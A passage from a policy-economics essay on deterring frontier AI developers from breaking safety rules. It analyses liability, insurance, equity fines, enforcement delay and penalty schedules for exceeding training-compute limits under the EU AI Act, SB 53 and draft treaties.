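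Friedman doubts that rivals should always wait to pay until the developer has exhausted its own assets. The bankrupt developer might have been close to a breakthrough in safety, or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. He therefore considers letting the rivals step in earlier, perhaps with loans that the developer must repay. Without repayment, this would make the developer less careful. If the rivals covered everything above $100 billion, Firm A would save only $1 billion by taking the $5 billion precaution, instead of $2.2 billion. Friedman argues that the rivals would then watch the developer even more closely. They might, but nobody has tested that part of the proposal, so making the developer exhaust its assets first seems safer.

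### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

An insurer collects premiums before any accident, while the developer still has money. If the insurer charges careful developers less, even a firm that could never pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. Insurance has to be compulsory, because a firm with little to lose would not buy enough.

Insurance creates moral hazard too. Trout argues that it reduces accidents only when the insurer's efforts to make customers safer outweigh this effect. One American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. But some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information, since an insurer saves as much by defeating a lawsuit as by preventing the harm. Trout therefore prefers clear and strict liability, which leaves less for lawyers to argue about.

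The design of the requirement matters just as much. Trout contrasts a version he expects to achieve little with one he thinks could work.

| | Likely to achieve little | More likely to reduce risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many small harms | Named catastrophes that the insurer cannot exclude |
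| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | A financially strong insurer that the developer does not own outright |
| How the insurer behaves | Waits for accidents, then adjusts its prices | Studies the risk and tries to reduce it beforehand |

An insurance subsidiary owned by a single developer would do little to restrain it. Competing insurers are not ideal either, because one that pays for safety research also helps its competitors' customers. Trout prefers a single specialist insurer that the developers own together. If they refused to create one, the government could force the insurance industry to offer joint cover at a higher price. American nuclear operators have both a jointly owned insurer and joint cover from the insurance industry.

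Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to help them set a price. They told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for 6–10% of that amount, but probably not much more than $500 million. The cover is also small compared with the potential harm. If Firm A has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but a fair premium for $2 billion of cover is $20 million. A premium that small would give Firm A little reason to improve safety, so any real improvement would have to come from the insurer's conditions and inspections.

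Weil would require more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. A developer could release the model only if it found an insurer or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. This would give the insurer much more power, though only over models that the developer wants to release.

The law could instead require developers to keep a minimum amount of their own assets at stake. According to Trout, economic theory tends to favour this when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when the firm mainly controls how bad it is. A frontier developer influences both, so the theory does not clearly favour either option. A large minimum would also keep most start-ups out of the industry.

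### The state as insurer

Trout proposes that the government insure developers against risks that no private insurer will cover, and charge them for it. Anyone training a model above a compute threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power and the estimated risk. For a risk of human extinction, the fee is really a tax, because no government could compensate the victims.

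The United States has charged nuclear operators for government cover, but it based the fee on each plant's maximum power output, so operators could not lower it by being more careful. Trout wants AI fees to reflect the actual danger, estimated from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

Developers would have a reason to understate the danger. Trout's remedy is a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answers and predict everyone else's, and they earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents predict on average that 20% will call a disaster likely, and 35% do, those who called it likely earn a bonus. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most other people do too. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

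The fees would help pay for safety research through a formula that favours projects with many backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million in total, whereas a project given $4 million by a single developer would receive no extra money.

This proposal avoids the worst problems of Weil's, because the developer pays in advance and nobody has to wait for an accident. But the experts surveyed can be honest and still badly wrong. If they mistake a 1-in-400 chance of disaster for a 1-in-1,000 chance, the fee is only 40% of what it should be. Trout acknowledges that both the scoring method and the funding formula need more testing.

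### Fines paid in shares

The British bank Standard Chartered allegedly hid transactions with Iranian clients that earned it about $7 billion. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, notes that the bank paid only $674 million in American penalties. If its chance of getting caught was 25%, a deterrent fine would have been $28 billion, which would almost certainly have bankrupted it.

In 1981 Coffee proposed a way around this, the equity fine, in which a court orders the company to issue new shares to a fund for crime victims. A trustee then sells the shares and uses the money to compensate the victims. To collect $4 billion from a company worth $20 billion, the court would give the fund 20% of all shares, including the new ones. It would value the shares at their price before the scandal, so that the fall in price did not increase the penalty.

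The company keeps all its cash, so it can still pay its staff and debts. Existing shareholders bear the loss, along with managers who own shares or options. Coffee expected judges to be more willing to impose large fines if they did not have to worry about closing factories. An equity fine can also take a share of future profits, which makes it especially useful against young companies with high valuations and little cash.

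At p = 25%, Firm A's shareholders would have to risk losing more than 36% of the company, which is the $80 billion divided by the firm's $220 billion value. The firm would not need any cash because it would pay by issuing about 57 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

As with an order that sets a developer back in the race, the court would not need to know what winning was worth. The violation accounts for 2 of the 22 percentage points in Firm A's chance of winning, and dividing 2/22 by 25% gives a stake of 36%, whatever the prize is worth. If Firm A won, the stake would be worth $364 billion.

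Critics might call a fine like this nationalisation, but Coffee's plan would require the trustee to diversify the fund's holdings, so the fund would not run the company indefinitely. Critics might also say that the fine punishes innocent shareholders. Coffee argued that an equity fine spreads the loss more widely than a cash fine that leads to layoffs, because most shareholders own shares in several companies but most workers have only one job. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution is a bigger problem because it forbids excessive fines. In 1998 the Supreme Court found that forfeiting even $357,144 was out of proportion to one man's offence. Coffee suggests that a law could limit equity fines to twice the gain or the victims' loss. If a court used the gain, Firm A's limit would be $40 billion, which deters only when p is above 50%.

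Some of the expected benefits may not apply to AI developers either. Coffee thought managers would fear a rival buying the fund's shares and taking over the company. At Anthropic, a single share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the directors, so buying the fund's shares would not give a rival control. Scotland and Australia have studied equity fines and drafted legislation, but the United States has taken no steps to adopt them.

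### Careless accidents and deliberate violations

The table shows what each proposal would do about the violation that gains either firm $20 billion.

| Proposal | When payment falls due | Would it deter Firm A? | Would it deter Firm B? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punitive damages | After a small accident | Only if the added risk is worth more than $20 billion | No |
| Shared residual liability | After a catastrophe | Only if rivals notice the violation | Only if rivals notice and can stop it |
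| Compulsory insurance | Before any accident | Only if the insurer notices the violation | Only if the insurer notices and can stop it |
| State insurance fee | Before each declared training run | No | No |
| Minimum assets, with confiscation | After a proven violation | Yes, even without the minimum | Yes, if the minimum is above $60 billion |
| Equity fine | After a proven violation | Yes, above 36% | No |

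Punitive damages require an injured plaintiff, so a developer would owe none for a secret training run that hurts nobody. Even if the formula worked perfectly, the developer would pay only for the risk it created. For the skipped test, with its 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, Firm A would pay $10 billion on average, which is half of what it gains.

Insurers do not normally cover deliberate wrongdoing. Neither they nor rival developers could fine Firm A, but they might catch it. If their inspections raised p from 25% to 35%, the sanction needed to deter the firm would fall from $80 billion to $57 billion. This would help only if a regulator could impose a sanction that large.

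The state's insurance fee could make secret training more attractive, because a developer that hides a run also avoids the fee. If the fee is $10 billion, Firm A's gain rises from $20 billion to $30 billion, and the sanction needed to deter it rises to $120 billion. The government would need strong penalties for evasion before it introduced the fee.

An equity fine cannot deter Firm B, whose entire value comes from the violation. Even if the court took every share, the firm would still expect to gain $15 billion. A minimum-assets rule could deter it by requiring the firm to put more than $60 billion of its own assets at risk before it trained a frontier model. Very few start-ups could raise that much, so the rule would work mostly by keeping them from training frontier models at all. Personal criminal liability could apply to the founders even if their company had no assets to seize.

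## Delay between the violation and the penalty

An $80 billion sanction is enough to make Firm A comply only if the firm pays at once. A real developer may have years to use its advantage before it pays, and it can earn a return on the money in the meantime. *Crime and (with a lag) punishment* (Listokin, 2007) gives the example of someone who can borrow at 10%, for whom a fine of $11 in a year is only as severe as a fine of $10 today.

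With delay included, the condition for breaking the rule becomes:

g > p × s × (1 − d)^T / (1 + r)^T

T is the enforcement lag, the number of years from the violation until the penalty is final and paid. The firm requires an annual return of r on its money, and d is the chance each year that enforcement lapses. Enforcement could lapse because a new government drops the case, legislators change the law, or key witnesses become unavailable.

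Suppose the lag is five years and Firm A requires an annual return of 15%. An $80 billion fine is then equivalent to about $40 billion today, so the fine must be about $161 billion to deter as much as an immediate $80 billion fine. If there is also a 10% chance each year that enforcement lapses, the case has only a 59% chance of lasting all five years, and the fine must be about $272 billion.

| Enforcement lag | Required return of 5% | Required return of 15% | 15%, with a 10% yearly chance of lapse | Required return of 31% |
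| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | $84 billion | $92 billion | $102 billion | $105 billion |
| 2 years | $88 billion | $106 billion | $131 billion | $137 billion |
| 5 years | $102 billion | $161 billion | $272 billion | $309 billion |
| 10 years | $130 billion | $324 billion | $928 billion | $1.2 trillion |

### Why start-ups discount so heavily

The right discount rate, r, depends on what the firm would otherwise do with the money. A rich company that can borrow at 5% has little to gain from paying late. A developer that is short of cash would spend the money on chips and researchers, so its r should be the return its investors demand.

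Gompers, Gornall and their co-authors surveyed venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2019). They found that the firms required an average return of 31% a year, and that late-stage firms required 29%. Private equity investors, who mostly buy established companies, reported requiring 20–25%.

Reaction Wheel's blog post *Discount rates in venture backed startups* (2023) explains why the discount rate is so high. People who put money into venture funds have historically earned about 20% a year. The fund managers keep a fifth of the profits, so the companies have to earn about 25%. If half of the companies fail and the rest take six years to pay out, those that succeed have to return about 40% a year. Nobody knows which ones will succeed, so investors demand 40% from all of them.

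At an annual discount rate of 40%, the sanction needed after five years is $430 billion. But part of that rate reflects the chance that the company fails, which the example of Firm A and Firm B already counts as losing the race. A 25% rate avoids counting failure twice and reduces the sanction to $244 billion. Executives may be more impatient than their investors, since someone who plans to leave in three years has little reason to worry about a fine due in five.

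### How long large cases take

Five years would be quick for a large case against a technology company. The British price-comparison site Foundem accused Google in 2009 of demoting Google's competitors in search results, according to *On September 10 2024 we have reached the end*, a summary by the law firm Hammarskiöld. The European Commission opened its investigation on November 30, 2010 (Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Court of Justice ruling on Google for abuse of dominance*) and then spent several years on settlement talks that failed.

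The rest of the timeline comes from *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024). The Commission fined Google on June 27, 2017, the General Court upheld the fine on November 10, 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on September 10, 2024. Foundem had closed in 2016, before the fine. According to Fortune India, the founders later said they might have reconsidered bringing the case if they had known it would take 15 years.

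Intel's case has lasted even longer. Its rival AMD complained to the Commission in 2000, according to Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end*, and the Commission began its investigation in 2004 and imposed a fine of €1.06 billion on May 13, 2009 (LexBlog). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025) lists what followed:

- In 2014 the General Court dismissed Intel's appeal.
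- In 2017 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back.
- In 2022 the General Court annulled much of the original decision because the Commission had not sufficiently proved some of the conduct.
- In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the remaining conduct.
- On December 10, 2025, the General Court cut this to €237 million, 22% of the original fine. Intel could still appeal on points of law.

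Privacy cases can be slow too. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained in 2013 about Facebook's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland's regulator fined Meta over those transfers in 2023, and Meta appealed.

| Case | Complaint | First fine | Latest judgment listed | Sanction needed for Firm A if it paid at the first fine | Sanction needed if it paid at the latest judgment |
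| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Shopping | 2009 | 2017 | 2024 | $245 billion | $651 billion |
| Intel | 2000 | 2009 | 2025 | $281 billion | $2.6 trillion |
| Meta's data transfers | 2013 | 2023 | none | $324 billion | unknown |

The last two columns assume a 15% return, exclude the risk of lapse, and measure the delay from the complaint. The first of the two may be the better guide, because an appeal to the Court of Justice does not in principle suspend the judgment. Even so, a lag of eight to ten years triples or quadruples the required sanction.

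These cases took a long time partly because the law was unclear. The Google and Intel cases depended on difficult questions about when a dominant company harms competition, whereas a court could decide fairly quickly whether a developer had registered a training run. California sued OpenAI only four months after the Hugging Face incident. But a developer facing an $80 billion fine would have a strong incentive to appeal as often as it could.

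### How far AI moves during one case

OpenAI released GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 between Google's fine in 2017 and the final judgment in 2024. Releases have since come faster, with GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, in September 2026. At that pace, OpenAI would release four or five generations during a five-year case and about 14 during one as long as Google's.

Version numbers are partly marketing, but direct measurements also suggest that progress has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also thinks the company made as much progress on benchmarks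 in the past year as in the previous two. If that pace continued, models would improve as much during a five-year case as they would have in ten years at the old rate.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

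Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, discusses the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. This length used to double every seven months, but among recent models it has doubled about every 3.5 months. A five-year case would span eight or nine doublings at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long, but even the slower one would make the model in dispute obsolete long before the judgment.

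METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and finds no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. A lead gained by breaking a rule might therefore grow while the case was still in court.

### A winner that nobody can punish

If a case lasts longer than the race, the authority may no longer be able to punish the winner. A company with transformative AI might be able to resist the state, or the state might depend on the company too much to risk damaging it. The authority could then punish only the losers. In the example, a losing firm is worth nothing, so the expected penalty is zero regardless of the size of the fine or the chance of detection. Firm A and Firm B would both keep their full $20 billion gain.

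Dependence is the more familiar of the two dangers, because authorities already hesitate to impose fines that would hurt bystanders. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, note that politicians may also protect companies they consider important. *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, & Capital Structure* finds that at least 96% of US federal fines, by value, are imposed by bodies that are allowed to reduce a penalty to limit the harm to others.

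But winning may not make a firm immune from penalties. Google was already dominant when the Commission fined it, and it still lost. Meta is worth nearly $2 trillion, and a state court ordered it to pay $25 billion. A $1 trillion prize would leave Firm A smaller than Meta, so a firm that expected to escape the law altogether would have to expect a much larger prize, which would also raise its gain from the violation.

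States also keep a great deal of power over a company. They can cut off the electricity to its data centres, arrest its executives and cancel its contracts. Even the owners' claim to the profits depends on courts that enforce shareholders' rights. This objection is strong as long as officials are willing to act, but a government that relied on Firm A for its defence might hesitate to switch off the firm's computers.

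A firm's lead may also be short. If rivals catch up within a year, the government can turn to another supplier, and a firm that was too necessary to punish in the second year may be easy to punish in the fifth. That is less likely if self-improving AI extends the lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that such improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

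As with the chance of a government rescue, even confiscation stops deterring Firm A if the firm believes a winner is more than 64% likely to be immune from punishment.

Penalties can also deter a violation more easily if losing firms still have valuable assets to confiscate. Suppose a losing firm keeps a business worth $100 billion. The violation then gains Firm A only $18 billion, because winning is worth $900 billion more than losing. If winners are immune but the state confiscates the business of any loser it catches, Firm A expects to lose 25% × 78% × $100 billion, or $19.5 billion, which is slightly more than the gain and so just enough to deter it. However, once the firm has broken the rule, it can be sure of escaping punishment only by winning.

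### Acting before the final judgment

A court or regulator can remove the advantage before the race ends by issuing an interim order while the case is still going on. If a violation puts Firm A seven weeks ahead, pausing its training for seven weeks cancels the gain. If the authority did this in half of all cases and the chance of a final sanction stayed at 25%, the expected gain would fall to $10 billion. The fine needed after a five-year lag would then fall from $161 billion to about $80 billion, which is about what it would be with no delay and no pauses.

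An interim order that mistakenly paused an innocent firm for seven weeks would cost it $20 billion, so interim orders should be short, with a quick hearing before a judge. They are useless if the authority discovers the violation only after the race is over.

Daily penalties do not solve the problem of delay if the total is due only after the last appeal. They also need to grow over time. To keep up with a 15% annual return on $80 billion, a daily penalty would have to start at about $33 million and average about $57 million in the fifth year.

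Listokin proposes raising fines with the length of the delay, much as courts add interest to civil awards for the time before judgment. At a 15% interest rate, Firm A would gain nothing by dragging out its appeals. At 5%, the $80 billion fine would grow to only $102 billion in five years, well short of the $161 billion needed to offset the delay, so the original fine would have to be $126 billion.

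US environmental enforcement shows that a good penalty formula does not ensure that violations are unprofitable. Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* describes an Environmental Protection Agency rule of thumb that a polluter saves 5% of the deferred capital cost for each year it delays compliance. Yet Atkinson found that 36% of the Clean Air Act violations he studied were still profitable after the fine, including almost every large one. The agency could legally have imposed a larger penalty in every profitable case, and its own policies called for one.

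Interest also doesn't help if the winner of the race refuses to pay, but escrow does, because a neutral third party holds the money until the case ends. If Firm A had to hand over the money a year after the violation, when the authority made its first finding, the required sanction would be $92 billion. The firm would give up control of the money before it could become powerful enough to refuse, and the state could still collect if the firm later lost the race.

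Having to put money in escrow would also hurt an innocent firm. If the escrow account paid 5% and Firm A could have earned 15% elsewhere, tying up $92 billion would cost it about $9 billion a year. Firm A might also have trouble raising that much cash, and Firm B could not raise it at all.

A penalty set as a share of the company avoids much of this, because it grows with the company. For Firm A, the $80 billion is 36% of its $220 billion value after the violation. If investors get the 15% return they require, on average the firm is worth $442 billion five years later, and 36% of that is $161 billion. The authority does not have to estimate the firm's required return or add interest.

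A penalty set as a share of turnover also grows over time, sometimes faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025. The EU's cap of 3% of the previous year's turnover would rise with revenue, but it starts much too low.

An equity fine is the simplest way to collect a share of the company's value, but the law would have to stop the firm from moving its assets or diluting the state's claim before the judgment. The company's growth also does not make up for the risk that the penalty lapses. With a 10% chance of lapse each year, the required share rises from 36% with no delay to 62% after a five-year delay, and after about nine and a half years even the whole company is not enough. A winning developer beyond the reach of the law could also refuse to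 issue the shares, so cash in escrow is safer in that case.

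## Penalties that rise with the size of the breach

So far Firm A has had only one violation to consider, but a real developer can also choose how far to break a rule. It could exceed a limit on training slightly or by a factor of ten. If both breaches carry the same penalty, a firm that means to exceed the limit anyway has no reason to stop at the smaller one. Marginal deterrence is the incentive for such a firm to choose the smaller breach.

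Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* includes rules for offenders whom the law fails to stop. If someone can choose between two offences, the punishment for the worse one should be heavy enough to make the lesser one more attractive. Once someone has settled on an offence, each further part of the harm should add to the punishment.

The economist George Stigler (1974) used the same idea in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* to explain why a state should not punish every offence as heavily as possible, even though Becker's case for high fines and rare detection might suggest doing so. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Stigler concluded that expected penalties should rise with expected gains, so that a larger offence never leaves the offender better off than a smaller one.

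### Two ways to exceed a training limit

Suppose a law limits the computation in any one training run. Firm A would gain $4 billion from a run at twice the limit and $20 billion from a run at ten times the limit. In either case, it has a 25% chance of being penalized. The table shows the firm's gain minus the expected penalty.

| Fines for the smaller and larger run | Run at twice the limit | Run at ten times the limit | Firm A's choice |
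| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion for either | $1.5 billion | $17.5 billion | larger run |
| $10 billion and $84 billion | $1.5 billion | −$1 billion | smaller run |
| $20 billion and $84 billion | −$1 billion | −$1 billion | complies |

For full compliance, the fine has to exceed $16 billion for the smaller run and $80 billion for the larger one. To make the firm prefer the smaller run, only the gap between the fines matters:

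F₂ − F₁ > (g₂ − g₁) / p

F₁ and g₁ are the fine and gain for the smaller run, and F₂ and g₂ are the fine and gain for the larger one. For Firm A, the gap must exceed $64 billion.

A flat fine of $84 billion would also make Firm A comply, so a fine that is high enough does not have to rise with the size of the breach. But a developer that expects twice Firm A's gain from each run would choose the larger run under that fine, because it would still make $19 billion on average from the larger run and lose $13 billion on the smaller one. Fines of $20 billion for the smaller run and $150 billion for the larger would not stop this developer either, but it would choose the smaller run, expecting to keep $3 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

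Stigler also warned that doubling or halving an otherwise good schedule of penalties distorts it. If the authority settled every case for half the official fine, the fines of $10 billion and $84 billion would become $5 billion and $42 billion. Firm A would then expect to keep $2.75 billion from the smaller run and $9.5 billion from the larger one, so it would switch to the larger. Subtracting the same fixed sum from both fines would preserve the gap between them.

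### Looking harder for larger runs

The authority can also make the larger run less attractive by raising the chance of catching it. With a flat fine of $50 billion and p at 25%, Firm A expects to make $7.5 billion from the larger run. If the authority raised p to 50% for runs of that size, the firm would expect to lose $5 billion on the run, so it would comply.

Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) shows that if one general level of enforcement gives every act the same chance of detection, sanctions should rise more steeply with harm when people can choose between acts. But if the authority can choose how hard to look for each act, the best sanctions are equal, because it can make the worse act riskier for offenders by searching harder for it.

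Larger runs are probably easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site of that size could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, but would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶. However, the larger run is no easier to find if a developer carries it out in a known data centre, because the building looks the same for both runs.

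### Which thresholds forbid training

The frontier AI laws now in force in the EU and California do not limit training the way the law in the example does. Their compute thresholds only trigger duties. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra obligations for its developer. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which triggers duties to publish and report.

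The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a pending Senate bill, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to LegiSletter's *S. 2938*. It would ban developers from releasing a model above that threshold unless they take part in a federal evaluation programme, but it would not ban them from training one.

Draft treaties go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI far smarter than people. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with others by Al Ramiah and colleagues, by Miotti and colleagues, and by Aguirre.

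| Rule | Duties, approval or monitoring above | Training forbidden above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | no limit |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | no limit |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10²⁶ FLOP | no limit |
| Scher and colleagues (draft treaty) | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (draft treaty) | not listed | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre (proposals) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

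The loosest proposed limit is 1,000 times the strictest. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times the strictest limit and 0.4% of the loosest. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they admit, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

If the law forbids training above a limit, the size of the breach is the excess computation. When a threshold triggers duties instead, the developer breaks the law by failing to do something, such as run a test or file a report. A model ten times over the EU's threshold brings the same duties as one just above it. The fine should therefore depend mainly on what the developer failed to do, although skipping a test on a much larger model is probably worse.

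### Violations, days, FLOP and turnover

Lawmakers can make a fine proportional to several things, most of which have little to do with the size of a training run. In this table, Firm A's smaller run takes 100 days. Its larger run takes either 500 days on the same chips or 100 days on five times as many.

| Basis of the fine | Run at twice the limit | Run at ten times the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
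| $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 million per day | $100 million | $100 million to $500 million |
| $17 billion for each multiple of the limit in excess | $17 billion | $153 billion |
| Up to 3% of turnover | up to $1.5 billion | up to $1.5 billion |

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a very large breach can cost no more than a moderate one. Charging per violation can even favour one large breach over several smaller ones. Suppose five separate runs at twice the limit would together gain Firm A the same $20 billion as one run at ten times the limit. At $10 billion per violation and p = 25%, the expected penalty is $12.5 billion for the five runs and $2.5 billion for the single run. As Stigler observed, committing more offences also raises the chance of getting caught at least once, which is 76% for the five runs.

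A developer can reduce a daily fine on a training run by using more chips and finishing sooner. Daily fines make more sense for the release of a model, because the developer can withdraw it at any time. The Risk Evaluation Act would charge at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says this would hurt even the largest companies, but a full year at that rate costs $365 million, less than 2% of Firm A's $20 billion gain. The federal draft in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* caps the fine at $1 million a day.

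**Per FLOP.** A charge for excess computation is the only one of the four that depends directly on the size of the run. It has to exceed $16 billion for each multiple of the limit to deter the smaller run, which is more than enough to deter the larger one. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP and an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent, the extra computation for the smaller run would cost about $140 million, and the fine would be over 100 times that.

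A constant charge per FLOP works here because the gain from a run rises more slowly than the amount by which the run exceeds the limit. The larger run exceeds the limit by nine times as much as the smaller one but yields only five times the gain. If the larger run produced an AI that could improve itself, the gain might be $200 billion instead. The charge would then have to exceed $89 billion for each multiple of the limit, or the rate per FLOP would have to rise with the size of the run.

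A fine set as a percentage of turnover rises with the size of the company, not the size of the breach, so the authority still has to decide how large a fine each breach deserves.

### When the cap is too low

Under a cap, once a breach is serious enough to bring the highest fine, making it worse does not increase the fine. Even if the European Commission fined Firm A nothing for a small breach and the full $1.5 billion for a large one, the expected penalties would differ by only $375 million. Firm A would still choose the large breach if doing so gained it over $375 million more than the small one would.

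Lawmakers who cannot impose an adequate fine for the larger run may have to lower the fine for the smaller one. Suppose the cap is $70 billion. Firm A expects to keep $2.5 billion from the larger run, so it will choose the smaller run only if the fine for the smaller run is below $6 billion. If that fine is $5 billion, the firm expects to keep $2.75 billion and chooses the smaller run. If the cap is $60 billion, lowering the fine for the smaller run no longer works, because the firm expects to keep $5 billion from the larger run, which is more than it could gain from the smaller run with no fine at all.

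The low first fine deters fewer small breaches. If it is $5 billion, any developer that expects to gain more than $1.25 billion from a small breach will commit one, including developers that a $20 billion fine would have stopped. Rivals may then exceed the limit too, to keep up. The case for the low fine depends on how much more dangerous the larger run is. If the smaller run is nearly as dangerous, a high fine for both is better, even though some firms will respond by choosing the larger run.

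*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) models people who choose how much of a harmful activity to do, and an authority that monitors every level equally but can vary prosecution and punishment. In this model, the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and some very minor acts should be legal. Scher and colleagues' draft similarly lets anyone train below 10²² FLOP without asking permission. But a developer could treat tolerance above the strict limit as a new limit, so it is safer to place the harmless range below that limit than to forgive breaches just above it.

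### Computation as a measure of danger

Training computation is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) describes a capability that might take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might reach the same capability by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. A fine based on training computation doesn't count this extra computation, which happens during inference, when people use the finished model.

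*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters that are already monitored. If so, the authority could count computation used for inference as well as training, but it would have to distinguish heavy use by a single model from ordinary use by millions of customers.

Better algorithms would also make a fixed schedule punish the wrong runs. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a legal run at the limit would produce a model that once took nine times the limit. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as technology changes, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027.

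*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Sara Hooker, who goes further and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is strong against using computation alone to decide which models are safe, but weaker against using it to set penalties for breaking a limit that already exists. Developers buy computing power because they expect it to help them win, so the amount they use gives some indication of their gain, even when it is a poor measure of the danger. They also know that amount before they start, while nobody can be sure of a model's capabilities until after training.

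The best schedule would probably use excess computation to set a minimum fine, then add to it if tests showed that the model was especially dangerous. More detail may not help. Bentham warned that people will not keep an intricate set of penalties in mind. Frontier developers have lawyers who can keep track of them, but each extra step in the schedule would give those lawyers another boundary to dispute.

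### Splitting a run into parts

A developer may try to disguise one large run as several small ones. If the fine is $10 billion for a run at twice the limit and $84 billion for one at ten times the limit, five runs at twice the limit would bring at most $50 billion in fines, $34 billion less than the single large run. A developer could also train ten models exactly at the limit and pay no fine.

Training several smaller models instead of one large one may be what lawmakers want. If the models remain separate and each is less capable than the large one would have been, the limit has worked. The danger is that the developer combines the parts, for instance by training a model up to the limit and then continuing its training under another name.

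SB 53 counts all stages of a model's training toward its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, the total includes computation used for the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on more specific data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. Two stages of 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore put a model over the threshold. But the definition does not mention the computation used to train a second model whose outputs become training data for the first, which could be a way around the threshold.

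The EU also counts cumulative computation, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification should count as creating a new model. This protects small companies that adapt someone else's model. A penalty schedule could keep that protection and still add up all the computation that one developer, its affiliates and its contractors use on the same line of models.

Draft treaties can also limit chips. Scher and colleagues would ban any collection of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the strict limit of 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval. A secret run above the strict limit would therefore be very slow, unless a developer linked many small sites together.

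### A reason to turn back

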